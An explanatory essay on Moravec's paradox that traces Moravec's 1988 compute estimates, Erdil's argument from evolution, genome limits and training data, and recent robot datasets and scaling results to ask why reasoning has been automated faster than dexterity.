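# Moravec's paradox after large language models: fast gains in reasoning, slow gains in robotics

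## What Moravec observed in 1988 and how he explained it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is easier to build into machines than human-level perception and movement. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who described the pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that computers could by then match adults at checkers and on intelligence-test problems, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. For people, the order of difficulty is reversed, since an adult has to think to play checkers but a small child can cross a cluttered room without apparent effort.

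Large language models (LLMs) have revived interest in the paradox. These neural networks learn mainly from text to predict and produce language, and they now also reason and work as agents. Their reasoning has improved quickly, while robots have improved more slowly at sensorimotor skills, which combine sensing with movement, as in walking, grasping or tightening a bolt by feel. Whether Moravec's explanation was right therefore matters to anyone who wants to know when machines will do physical work.

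*On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the 1988 passage at length. Moravec begins by recalling that in the early 1970s, some creators of successful reasoning programs seemed to suspect that robotics was going badly because less able people had gone into it. He compared this to the snobbery of theorists towards experimentalists in physics. By 1988, too many demonstrations had accumulated for that explanation to be credible, and Moravec concluded that the tasks themselves were difficult.

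### The Stanford Cart

Moravec had reached this view by working on a robot. As a doctoral student at Stanford University in the 1970s, he took over the Stanford Cart, a metal plate on bicycle wheels with a camera on top, and turned it into one of the first self-steering vehicles. The Cart stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed the camera's images, then rolled forward about a metre and stopped to compute again, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview Moravec gave that year.

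At that pace, the Cart took around two hours to cross a ten-metre room. The computer executed about a million instructions a second, so each metre took roughly 600 to 900 million instructions, assuming the program had the computer to itself. To move at a slow walking pace of one metre a second, the same program would have needed a computer several hundred times faster. All of this computation went into avoiding obstacles, and the Cart did not pick anything up.

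Moravec concluded that robotics lacked computing power more than it lacked ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow for even simple real-time stereo vision, which works out distances by comparing two views of a scene. Doing the work of the whole nervous system was even further out of reach. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

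McCarthy's position was more reasonable than it sounds today, because one program's slowness didn't rule out a faster method. According to Huxiu, Moravec replied that even if some super-algorithm existed, relying on bigger computers would be quicker and simpler than looking for it. In the essay *Ripples and Puddles* he partly conceded the point, writing that the belief that existing hardware was enough could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to extract meaning from even a snippet of it.

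### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's first estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, which he wrote up in 1974, compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits. He arrived at roughly a trillion operations a second. For *Mind Children* he wanted a better-supported estimate, so he started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood its circuitry better than that of any other major part of the nervous system, and computer vision programs already did a similar job.

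Moravec's 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* sets out the arithmetic. A human retina has about 100 million neurons, but its results leave through only about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about one patch of the image, indicating how the light there differs across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). The retina processes about ten such images a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect a single edge or movement. Hence:

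1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

That was the full power of a Cray 2, one of the world's leading supercomputers, as Moravec pointed out in the 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*. He then scaled the retina up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, which multiplied the figure by ten thousand and gave 10 trillion operations a second, or ten thousand Crays. The computers that roboticists were using fell short of this by a factor of ten million. (Later writers usually count in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single sum or product of two numbers. Moravec's unit is looser, though for an estimate this coarse the difference hardly matters.)

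The retina half of the calculation is fairly solid, but the scaling is much less so. It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per neuron as the retina does, and that programmers could one day write code for planning or speech as efficient as their code for finding edges. Nobody in 1988 could check either assumption. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, posted in 1998, Moravec scaled by size instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so his estimate rose to 100 trillion operations a second.

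A tenfold revision moves the forecast by only three to five years, because Moravec estimated that the computing power available at a given price had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year in the 1990s. He could therefore offer a date even though he was very unsure about the brain.

Later writers have cited 2010, 2028 and 2030 as the date Moravec gave in *Mind Children*, and the book contains a basis for each. Moravec wrote that if computing kept improving at its past rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The year 2028 comes from the phrase "human equivalence in 40 years", which some readers take as a forecast of humanlike intelligence and others as a forecast about hardware alone. In 2004, Moravec recalled the prediction as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. It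 seems best to treat 2010 and 2030 as dates for hardware at a stated price, and 2028 as a round figure for machines that match people.

The hardware forecast did well. Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, and by 2004 Moravec reported that the cluster had exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, earlier and more cheaply than the book had predicted. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) calls the 1988 prediction "remarkably accurate".

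No humanlike robot followed, however. One reason is that roboticists did not get to use the supercomputers. The vehicles of Seegrid, the company Moravec co-founded, steered themselves with about a billion operations a second, which put them level with a guppy on his own scale. Another reason is that his estimate covered the price of the computation needed to run a mind, but not training compute, the total computation used to train a system before anyone uses it. Even a correct price for brain-sized hardware leaves open how the hardware would acquire a brain's abilities. A revised version of Gwern's questions, suggested by the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro, includes one on this point, since modern developers often use enormous amounts of computation in training so that the system needs little to run afterwards.

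### Why evolution would make walking harder to copy than chess

The retina calculation gives a reason the robots of 1980 were slow. Moravec used natural selection to explain why the brain is so good at seeing and so mediocre at sums, which the calculation does not explain.

Moravec wrote in the 1988 passage that multicelled animals appeared about a billion years ago and have competed ever since for space, food and mates. The animal that most quickly produced a correct action from inconclusive perceptions often won, so selection kept improving the sensory and motor parts of the brain throughout that time. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec added that the parts of the brain devoted to rational thinking are not well organised, and that people are not very good at it in any absolute sense but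 had failed to notice because until recently they had no competition.

On this account, people misjudge difficulty because they use their best skills without effort or awareness. Checkers feels hard because the human brain is poorly equipped for it, but it need not be hard for a machine with different equipment. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, made a related point in *The Society of Mind* (1986): we are "least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, remarked that early researchers had identified intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging. In the 1980s he set out to build robots that would only sense and act.

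Moravec's favourite contrast between computers and people was arithmetic. In 1989 a computer worked out pi to more than a billion decimal places in a few months. William Shanks, who did the longest calculation by hand, spent several years on 707 digits, finished in 1873 and got every digit after the 527th wrong. Moravec judged that ordinary computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, and about equal to them in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving. A computer would therefore need the 10 trillion operations only to match the brain at the things the brain does extremely well, since a pocket calculator can already match it at long division.

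One weakness of this explanation is its evidence that reasoning is easy, which came from checkers, chess and test problems. These are closed domains, with fixed rules and clear feedback. Open domains such as law have neither, and no program of 1988 could practise law. Moravec was extrapolating from closed domains to open ones when he wrote that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult". In Gurevich and Blass's article, a dialogue with a former student, the student balks at this sentence.

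The other weakness is the inference from a skill's evolutionary age to the amount of computation it needs. Brains consume energy and selection favours efficiency, so a billion years of selection might well leave an animal with a skill that needs little computation. Long selection more plausibly raises the standard of performance that a machine has to meet. How much computation it takes to meet that standard is a separate question, which the retina arithmetic addresses only for the first stage of vision. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, tried to repair this part of the argument in 2024.

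### Three claims in one passage

Moravec's page and a half contains three claims that people often accept or reject together, although the evidence for each is different.

(a) An order: machines reach human level in reasoning before they reach it in perception and movement.

(b) A cause: older skills embody more evolutionary optimization, and so machines need more computation to match them.

(c) A dependence: human reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

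The order in (a) began as a description of existing programs, but *Mind Children* also presents it as a forecast. Moravec expected that robots working alongside people in half a century, around 2038, would reason "astonishingly better" than humans and roughly match them in perception and movement. He therefore expected the lag in perception and movement to last for decades but eventually end.

That order could hold even if the cause in (b) were wrong. Robots might trail because they lack money or training data, or because motors and fingers are hard to make, and evolution would have little to do with any of these causes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern to explain, and thinks the paradox reflects what AI researchers choose to work on.

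Claim (c) rests on the best-known phrase in the passage, where Moravec calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". The claim fits awkwardly with (a). If reasoning needs a foundation of sensorimotor knowledge, a machine without it should reason badly outside closed domains like checkers, and general reasoning should arrive with or after perception and movement. Moravec could avoid the conflict by limiting (c) to humans, as the wording permits, but the claim would then be of little use to an engineer.

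Gurevich and Blass did something close to a test of (c) in April 2024. They told Google's Gemini, an LLM, that they had put two animals of one kind and three of another into a closed space, and asked how many there would be. Gemini answered five, and gave the same answer for the total a month later. Neither answer allowed for the possibility that some of the animals might eat the others, die, or have young. That is the kind of mistake one would expect from a reasoner with no experience of the world. But in early May they found that Gemini had already improved on the same question, although it still had no body, so the example only weakly supports a strict version of the claim.

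Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world. Gurevich and Blass quote his comparison of the data that LLMs and children receive. An LLM at the time was trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, while a child's visual cortex has received about a quadrillion bytes by the age of four, fifty times as much. But raw bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, because one moment's view is nearly the same as the last, whereas people wrote the text to pass on what they had learned.

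### Moravec's view in 2026

Moravec stopped publishing and lecturing a few years after his second book, *Robot* (1999), and said almost nothing in public for about two decades. Huxiu reports that in the 2026 interview he thought AI was developing broadly as he had predicted and would not take much longer.

Moravec had imagined advanced AI as a program with purpose-built modules, in which engineers would code each ability and even each nuance of the machine's motives. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, with little human guidance about how. Geoffrey Hinton was working on them in the 1980s down the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take the work seriously. He thought it resembled a cargo cult, imitating a structure that nobody understood, and he was surprised that it led so quickly to machines that could pass for human in conversation.

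The admission matters for his explanation as well as for his record as a forecaster. If engineers had to write every ability by hand, the difficulty of a skill would depend on how well they understood it and how much computation it took to run. For a network that learns, difficulty also depends on the available training data, and in 1988 Moravec had no reason to ask whether there would be more usable records of people reasoning than of people using their hands.

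In 2026 he reported modest progress in robotics. He has owned several robot vacuum cleaners and considers the latest the first to do what he expected of such machines in the 1980s.

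## Erdil's argument from the brain, evolution and data

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts that natural selection helps explain why some skills are hard to copy, but begins with a counterexample to Moravec. Basic communication is a very old skill, yet computers are far better at it than people, measured by how much information they can exchange per second. If a skill's age decided how hard it was to build, machines should communicate badly.

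The comparison is generous to machines. Bandwidth is a single physical quantity, and engineers often beat biology on one of those without matching the whole skill. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of an aeroplane, which flies faster and higher than any bird but cannot dive into the water after a fish. Still, age alone can't be the explanation, because selection improves a skill only if being better at it helps an animal to leave offspring. Erdil therefore rebuilt the explanation, starting from how much computation a brain does. The argument runs as follows:

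1. The brain is a neural network that uses about 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 30 years.
2. The genome is far too small to store the brain's connections, so the brain has to learn them within one lifetime.
3. The AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computation and far more data, yet people still beat them at many tasks. For those tasks, the brain must have better algorithms.
4. Natural selection produced the better algorithms, mainly for skills that are old and that matter a great deal for reproduction.
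5. AI can make up for worse algorithms if it can train on much more data than a person meets in a lifetime.
6. Machines will therefore take over a task earlier if selection has done little to improve it and data for it are plentiful.

### Counting the brain's computation

The brain has around 100 billion neurons, with about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, or connections, between them. Erdil assumes that each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and counts each firing as roughly one FLOP. Hence:

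10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

That is similar to the raw processing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP

Erdil treats the result as the brain's training compute, which Moravec's estimate left out.

Erdil refers readers to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. He also settled on a lower firing rate than Erdil, 0.1 to 1 spike a second per neuron, and considered 100 too high. Spikes use energy, and by one estimate an average of only 1.8 a second per neuron would take more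 than the whole brain normally consumes. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, Carlsmith's rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ firings a second, a tenth of Erdil's figure at both ends of the range. After allowing for other processes, he found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second plausible.

Much of this uncertainty doesn't weaken Erdil's argument, which only requires that the brain used no more computation than the AI systems of 2024. A lower estimate makes the brain look even more efficient. But the top of Carlsmith's range would be a problem for the argument. At 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, the brain would use about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 years, which is probably more than any model had used by 2024.

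### The genome information bottleneck

If each of the 10¹⁴ connections stores one 8-bit number, together they hold 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs, at two bits each, come to 750 megabytes before compression. By either figure, the connections need over 100,000 times as much space as the genome. Eight bits may be too many, as Carlsmith cites estimates as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse. Even then the connections would need about 3 terabytes, some 4,000 times what the genome can hold.

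(Erdil also mentions that a human genome compresses to 4 megabytes, because people share nearly all their DNA. That figure measures how people differ from one another. It isn't the relevant one here, because the DNA that people share also helps to build their brains.)

The genome therefore can't list the brain's connections. Erdil concludes that it can specify only the brain's architecture, its learning rules and some basic instincts. Because of this genome information bottleneck, evolution is more like a search over designs rather than the training of a neural network. What an animal has learned disappears from its brain when it dies. Each new brain starts learning almost from scratch, and the designs that learn best survive.

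Zador had done similar arithmetic five years earlier but concluded that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ connections take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about half a million times the capacity of a one-gigabyte genome. Yet a colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. The genome can encode such abilities despite its small capacity because a short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

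*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) tested whether such compact rules could produce skilled behaviour. The team used a small network, acting as the genome, to generate the connections of a larger one, then tested the larger network before any further training. It scored 94% at recognising handwritten digits with a "genome" 322 times smaller than itself, against about 98% for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, it played almost perfectly at about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated cheetah ran well on its first attempt, though at only 4.9-fold compression.

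The human genome would need to achieve more than 100,000-fold compression, far beyond anything in these experiments. Shuvaev and colleagues also built their small networks by copying what the larger ones had learned, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. But the results do show that a small genome does not necessarily mean little inborn skill. Erdil, by contrast, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humans inherit some knowledge but not much, because the genome has so little space.

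Inborn skill is a bigger problem for Erdil's compute estimate than for the forecast. If walking is partly inborn, the estimate of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP for a lifetime leaves out work that evolution had already done, and the brain learns less efficiently than it seems to. But this head start would presumably be greatest for old skills such as walking, so those should still be the hardest for machines to match. Human babies also fit Erdil's account better than colts do, because people spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, as Zador agrees.

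### Where the brain has better algorithms

Erdil next argues by elimination that the brain's algorithms must be better than those of the AI systems of 2024. Epoch AI attributes differences in performance between AI systems to computation, data and algorithms. The 2024 systems had at least as much computation as the brain and had trained on far more data, so with equally good algorithms they would have been superhuman. But the brain's algorithms can't be better for everything, because many LLMs can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them. In a later podcast, Erdil and Barnett, who were colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed how the argument had become stronger. Erdil said that before about 2022, one could still have blamed the gap on models using less computation than the brain.

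"Algorithms" here covers everything except computation and data, so it could include inborn knowledge or a good pair of hands. The argument by elimination also has to hold for each task separately. An LLM has read far more than any person, but that doesn't show whether a robot has had more practice than a plumber at tightening pipes. If it has had less, worse data could explain its clumsiness without any difference in algorithms. Whether robots have more data than people is also disputed.

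Erdil uses two conditions to identify the tasks where the brain has the advantage. The skill must be old, because selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely useful to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread through most of a laboratory population. Being better at the skill must also have made a large difference to reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions, but the general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it, so Erdil thinks selection did little to improve it until human culture began to develop quickly.

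Erdil admits that more time helps only if a better design exists. If evolution found the best way of walking early on, the next hundred million years added nothing. He infers that better designs did exist because AI still performs poorly on some tasks. This argument is nearly circular, since the theory is meant to explain that poor performance, and Erdil himself says it is not decisive.

It can also be hard to say how old a skill is. In the 2025 interview, Patel objected that long-term planning separates people from other animals, so it must also be recent, and AI should soon master it. Erdil replied that animals can already pursue long-term goals. He thought people surpassed them because language and culture gave people much better material to learn from. Patel answered that evolution had instilled the lion's goal of catching a gazelle. They reach opposite forecasts from the same theory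 because they disagree about when planning evolved.

### The second factor: data

A learner with worse algorithms can still catch up if it has many more examples, so Erdil expects earlier automation where AI can train on much more data than a person could see in a lifetime. The main example is language, for which there is far more text than anyone could read. Language is also recent. Tamay Besiroglu, who joined Erdil in the interview with Patel, said its advanced form is perhaps 100,000 years old, which left evolution relatively little time to optimise the brain for it. Both factors favour AI, and fluent chatbots did arrive before autonomous robots.

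But both factors favour machines at language, so we can't tell from language which mattered more. An old skill with plentiful data would be a better test, and Erdil's essay contains one. Drawing a box around each cat in a photograph depends on vision, which is among the oldest skills, yet by his account machines matched people at this task in the 2010s. That was before chatbots became fluent. Zador points out that the huge collections of labelled images used in training would have been very hard to assemble before Google. Finding cats is only a small part of seeing, but the case suggests that enough data can outweigh a very long evolutionary head start.

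### The variance test

Moravec thought people misjudge difficulty because they use their best skills without effort. Erdil adds that strong natural selection for a trait leaves people much alike in it. Nobody expects one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's for genetic reasons, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest, so a task that everyone does about equally well looks easy. They therefore think chess is harder than language and language is harder than muscle control, but Erdil believes the true order is the reverse.

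This leads to a rule of thumb called the variance test. The wider the performance gap between the median person and the best people with equal training time, the earlier AI should automate the task. Training time has to be equal because the gap might otherwise only reflect differences in practice.

In the podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed chess as an example. Elo ratings are based on results against other players, and a middling club player is rated about 1,200 and a world champion about 2,800. Computers needed roughly 100,000 times more computation to go from the first level to the second, although the two humans have brains of similar size. Erdil said sprinting shows no such gap. He also said that Moravec had not stated the rule explicitly and that it has counterexamples.

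The chess gap is measured in computation, however, while the sprinting gap is measured in seconds. Comparing them requires knowing how much more computation a robot needs to run like a champion than like an average person. The chess example also shows that a wide gap can delay automation as well as hasten it. A chess program could pass the average player early and still need 100,000 times more computation to beat the champion. The test is therefore a better guide to when machines reach ordinary competence than to when they outdo experts.

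Commenting on a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stuart Buck doubted that there was a real paradox. He argued that walking and talking seem easy because nobody remembers the first few years of life, when they had to learn both from scratch. Another commenter replied that people call a skill easy if they are likely to acquire it with some effort. Nearly everyone learns to walk well through an ordinary upbringing, whereas the same amount of training in chess or maths would leave people differing much more in ability. The reply seems right, because forgotten effort can't explain why almost all infants succeed.

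Buck then pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose level hardly anyone could reach however much they trained. The commenter answered that people have not been doing gymnastics or playing basketball for long, but they have always walked and run. The fastest marathon took around two hours, and a random 30-year-old could perhaps walk the 42 kilometres in nine, only 4.5 times as long. In chess, a random person given 4.5 times as much time as the best players would still lose, except under extreme time limits such as 4.5 seconds against one second.

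This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Marathon results are measured in time, whereas time in chess is a resource that players use during the game. If only wins count, the walker also loses every race. The example also doesn't meet Erdil's condition of equal training, since elite runners train for years and the walker has not trained at all. Equal training would probably narrow both gaps, but nobody in the exchange estimated by how much.

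Deciding what counts as an old activity is also difficult. Gymnastics is new, but it relies on balance and strength, which are old. Assembling IKEA furniture, which Barnett suggested as a benchmark for robots because most people can do it, is newer than chess. A forecaster who may choose between the age of the task and the age of the skills behind it can explain away almost any counterexample.

Biologists have also studied whether strong selection leaves little variation, and the answer depends on the measure. Heritability is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from the additive effects of their genes. Evolvability is the additive genetic variance divided by the square of the trait's average. *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species* (Zijmers, Abson and colleagues, 2026) compiled 3,209 estimates of heritability and 1,852 of evolvability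 from plants and animals. Heritability was lowest for traits closely tied to survival and reproduction, which might seem to support Erdil, but evolvability was highest for behavioural traits, and the two measures were only weakly correlated (r = 0.24).

The study makes small differences between people weaker evidence of past selection, but it doesn't refute the variance test, because it didn't measure human skills such as grasping. The test measures how much people differ on a chosen scale, and a small difference could result from selection, from years of practice that everyone gets, or from a task that leaves little room to excel. Erdil recommends the test only as one signal among many.

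### The predicted order of automation

Erdil applies these ideas to four kinds of work that he expects AI to automate early, at least in part.

| Work | Evolutionary history | Training data | Gap between typical and best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in maths and science, including AI research | New, with little direct selection | Scarce | Large, according to anecdote |
| Software engineering | New, with no direct benefit to reproduction | Abundant | Substantial, but smaller than in management |
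| Novels, music and digital art | At most as old as language | Abundant | Large |
| Parts of senior management that can be done remotely | Very new | Probably very scarce | Very large |

Erdil did not worry much about the shortage of data in research, because developers could pay people to produce more or have AI systems generate it. He expected AI to make managers much more productive without replacing them, since there are social and legal reasons to keep humans in those roles.

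Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later, because their work demands dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists generally work in person too, but their jobs don't require complex perception or movement, so they are not in this late group. Erdil does not put them on the early list either, and he gives no estimates of data or variance for the late group. Surgery could be an awkward case, because if equally trained surgeons differ widely in skill, the variance test would point to early automation.

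Erdil calls his overall account "speculative" and advises forecasters to combine it with other methods, such as extrapolating recent trends. He predicts the order in which AI will master tasks, but not the dates. If robots mastered plumbing before AI could write good software, that would be evidence against him, but his order would hold whether plumbing came two years after software or fifty.

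## Rival explanations for slow robotics

Erdil attributes slow progress in robotics to the brain's better algorithms. He reaches this conclusion by elimination, so his argument depends on ruling out other explanations. Robots may have too little data to learn from, or their bodies may not be good enough. A sceptic can also deny that there is a pattern to explain, arguing that researchers notice only the tasks that fit the paradox.

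These explanations lead to different predictions. If robots lack data, more hours of the right recordings should close the gap without changes to hardware or learning method. If their hands are the problem, a person steering a robot by remote control should be clumsy too. If the choice of tasks created the pattern, it should disappear in a random sample of tasks. Only Erdil's explanation implies that a robot with a good body and as much experience as a person would still be far less skilled than that person.

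### The robot data gap

LLM developers started with a huge stock of text. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and points out that robots have nothing equivalent. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, measures the gap in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest dataset then reported from people steering robots came to about one year.

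Erdil's argument holds only if AI systems have had more data than people. This was not true of movement data in 2024, when robots had trained on about as many hours of it as a toddler has been awake.

The one-year dataset came from teleoperation, in which a person guides a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records camera images and the robot's joint positions. A model then learns to predict the next movement from the images. The recordings suit the robot exactly, but each hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they handle delicate objects badly, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

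Simulation can give robots almost unlimited practice without an operator. Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but not for handling objects, where the outcome depends on friction and slight deformations that are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Developers are working on this, and Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, describes how researchers now use NVIDIA's simulators to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the same path as LLMs, first imitating on a large scale and then learning by trial and error in simulation.

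The history of simulation also helps to separate data from evolutionary age. Animals walked on legs long before any of them had hands, so if age decided difficulty, walking should be harder for a machine than handling objects. Robots learned to walk first, as one would expect if data mattered more. (Walking may also need less precision, so data need not be the whole reason.)

YouTube has about 35,000 years of video of people, by Goldberg's count, but precise finger movements are very hard to recover from a flat image. Companies therefore pay people to wear cameras while they work. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a startup that recruits gig workers for this and says it has three leading AI labs as customers. NVIDIA has a million hours of first-person video with head and hand tracking and has released a tenth of it, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human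 motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). The tracking shows where the hands went but not how hard they pressed, and a robot's wrist has different limits from a person's.

A model can still learn from video that contains no motor commands. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) describes NVIDIA's GR00T 2, which predicts the next images as well as the next movements. Video of someone inserting a part therefore teaches the model what happens when the part meets the slot.

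Some developers record people using grippers instead of bare hands, which brings the movements closer to a robot's. The company Generalist has people wear pincers that capture small movements and images, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) relies mainly on data from handheld grippers, with a smaller amount from robots.

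### More hours than a young adult

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 117,000 hours by the age of 20 (16 × 365 × 20 = 116,800). Several datasets now exceed that, including those behind Generalist's two models, which the company describes in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) and in its announcement of GEN-1 (2026). Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected data from machines that sort parcels for customers.

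| Dataset | Hours | Multiple of 117,000 | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own robots (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*) | 7,200 | 0.06 | Robots in household tasks |
| GR00T 2, teleoperation (易) | 23,500 | 0.2 | People steering robots |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*) | 100,000 | 0.9 | People using grippers |
| Ambi Robotics (Goldberg) | 200,000 | 1.7 | Robots sorting parcels |
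| GEN-0 (Generalist) | 270,000 | 2.3 | Many tasks in homes and workplaces |
| GR00T 2, human video (易) | 403,000 | 3.4 | First-person video |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | 500,000 | 4.3 | People wearing recording devices |
| NVIDIA's full collection (O'Shei) | 1,000,000 | 8.5 | First-person video with hand tracking |

Goldberg calculated in August 2025 that at current rates it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data as ChatGPT had text. That rate was out of date by November, when Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours a week, more than the one-year dataset. NVIDIA's million hours equal about 114 years, which would reduce the gap to less than 1,000-fold. But Goldberg counted only recordings that include a robot's motor commands, and the largest such set in the table covers little besides parcels.

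By hours alone, Erdil's premise has therefore become true for robots, but they are still less capable than children, which favours the algorithmic explanation. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), cites fifteen challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson set for humanoid robots, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Any eight-year-old can do them, after at most 47,000 waking hours. GEN-1 trained on ten times as many hours, yet Generalist claims mastery only of simple tasks and says that the model is less reliable on some other tasks.

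However, a child's hours contain much more information. Children feel what they touch, choose what to try next and find out at once whether it worked, whereas these models learn mostly from recordings of other people. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents a dataset that combines touch with video and body movement, but it lasts 100 hours, or about six days of waking life. Children also spend much of their time doing nothing with their hands, though, and no child practises in thousands of different homes and warehouses.

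### What more data has bought so far

Generalist trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data and found that the error on a later task followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the number of recorded action sequences, and D_c and α are constants. Every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion, so each further improvement takes more data than the last. *EgoScale* (2026) reports a similarly regular relationship for 20,000 hours of human video, with no sign of levelling off. It also finds that lower prediction error went with better performance on real robots. NVIDIA says that increasing the data for its GR00T N1.7 model from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. If doubling it again took another twentyfold increase, the model would need 400,000 hours.

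These results seem to conflict on whether models also need to be bigger, but they can both be right if a model's size limits its performance only once there is enough data. Xiaomi's researchers tested up to 20,000 hours of data and found that adding data helped more than increasing the model from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Generalist, with 270,000 hours, found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving while those with 7 billion continued.

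Generalist noted that researchers had seen language models stall in this way only at around 10 million parameters, and suggested that Moravec was right that movement needs more computation than reasoning. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because predicting a movement and predicting a word are different tasks. Generalist gives its training compute only relative to its own 7-billion-parameter model, so we can't compare it with Erdil's estimate of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP for the brain.

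More data helps under either explanation, since Erdil also thinks more data can make up for worse algorithms. But we can't credit data with all the progress. Average success on a set of tasks was 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1, and Generalist attributes the gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 to better algorithms as well as more data and computation.

Once trained, a robot may learn new tasks almost as quickly as a person does. According to 易, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time at 50 unfamiliar tasks. After five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes in total, it succeeded 95% of the time. If such results hold for harder tasks, the brain's advantage would be that it needs little early experience, rather than that it learns each new skill better.

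### Hands and touch

Better recordings of touch would require better instruments, and a robot would need similar instruments to use what it had learned. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that a human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can bend) and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have 27 degrees of freedom, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none has made these sensors durable enough for heavy use. No robot hand matches the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. A wheeled robot can carry more weight, which makes strength and battery life less of a problem, but it can't climb stairs or step over clutter.

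Newman blames more than the robot's body. He thinks controlling a hand may be as difficult as building one, and he also lists planning and making sense of crowded scenes as obstacles. Erdil could argue that these are failures of algorithms.

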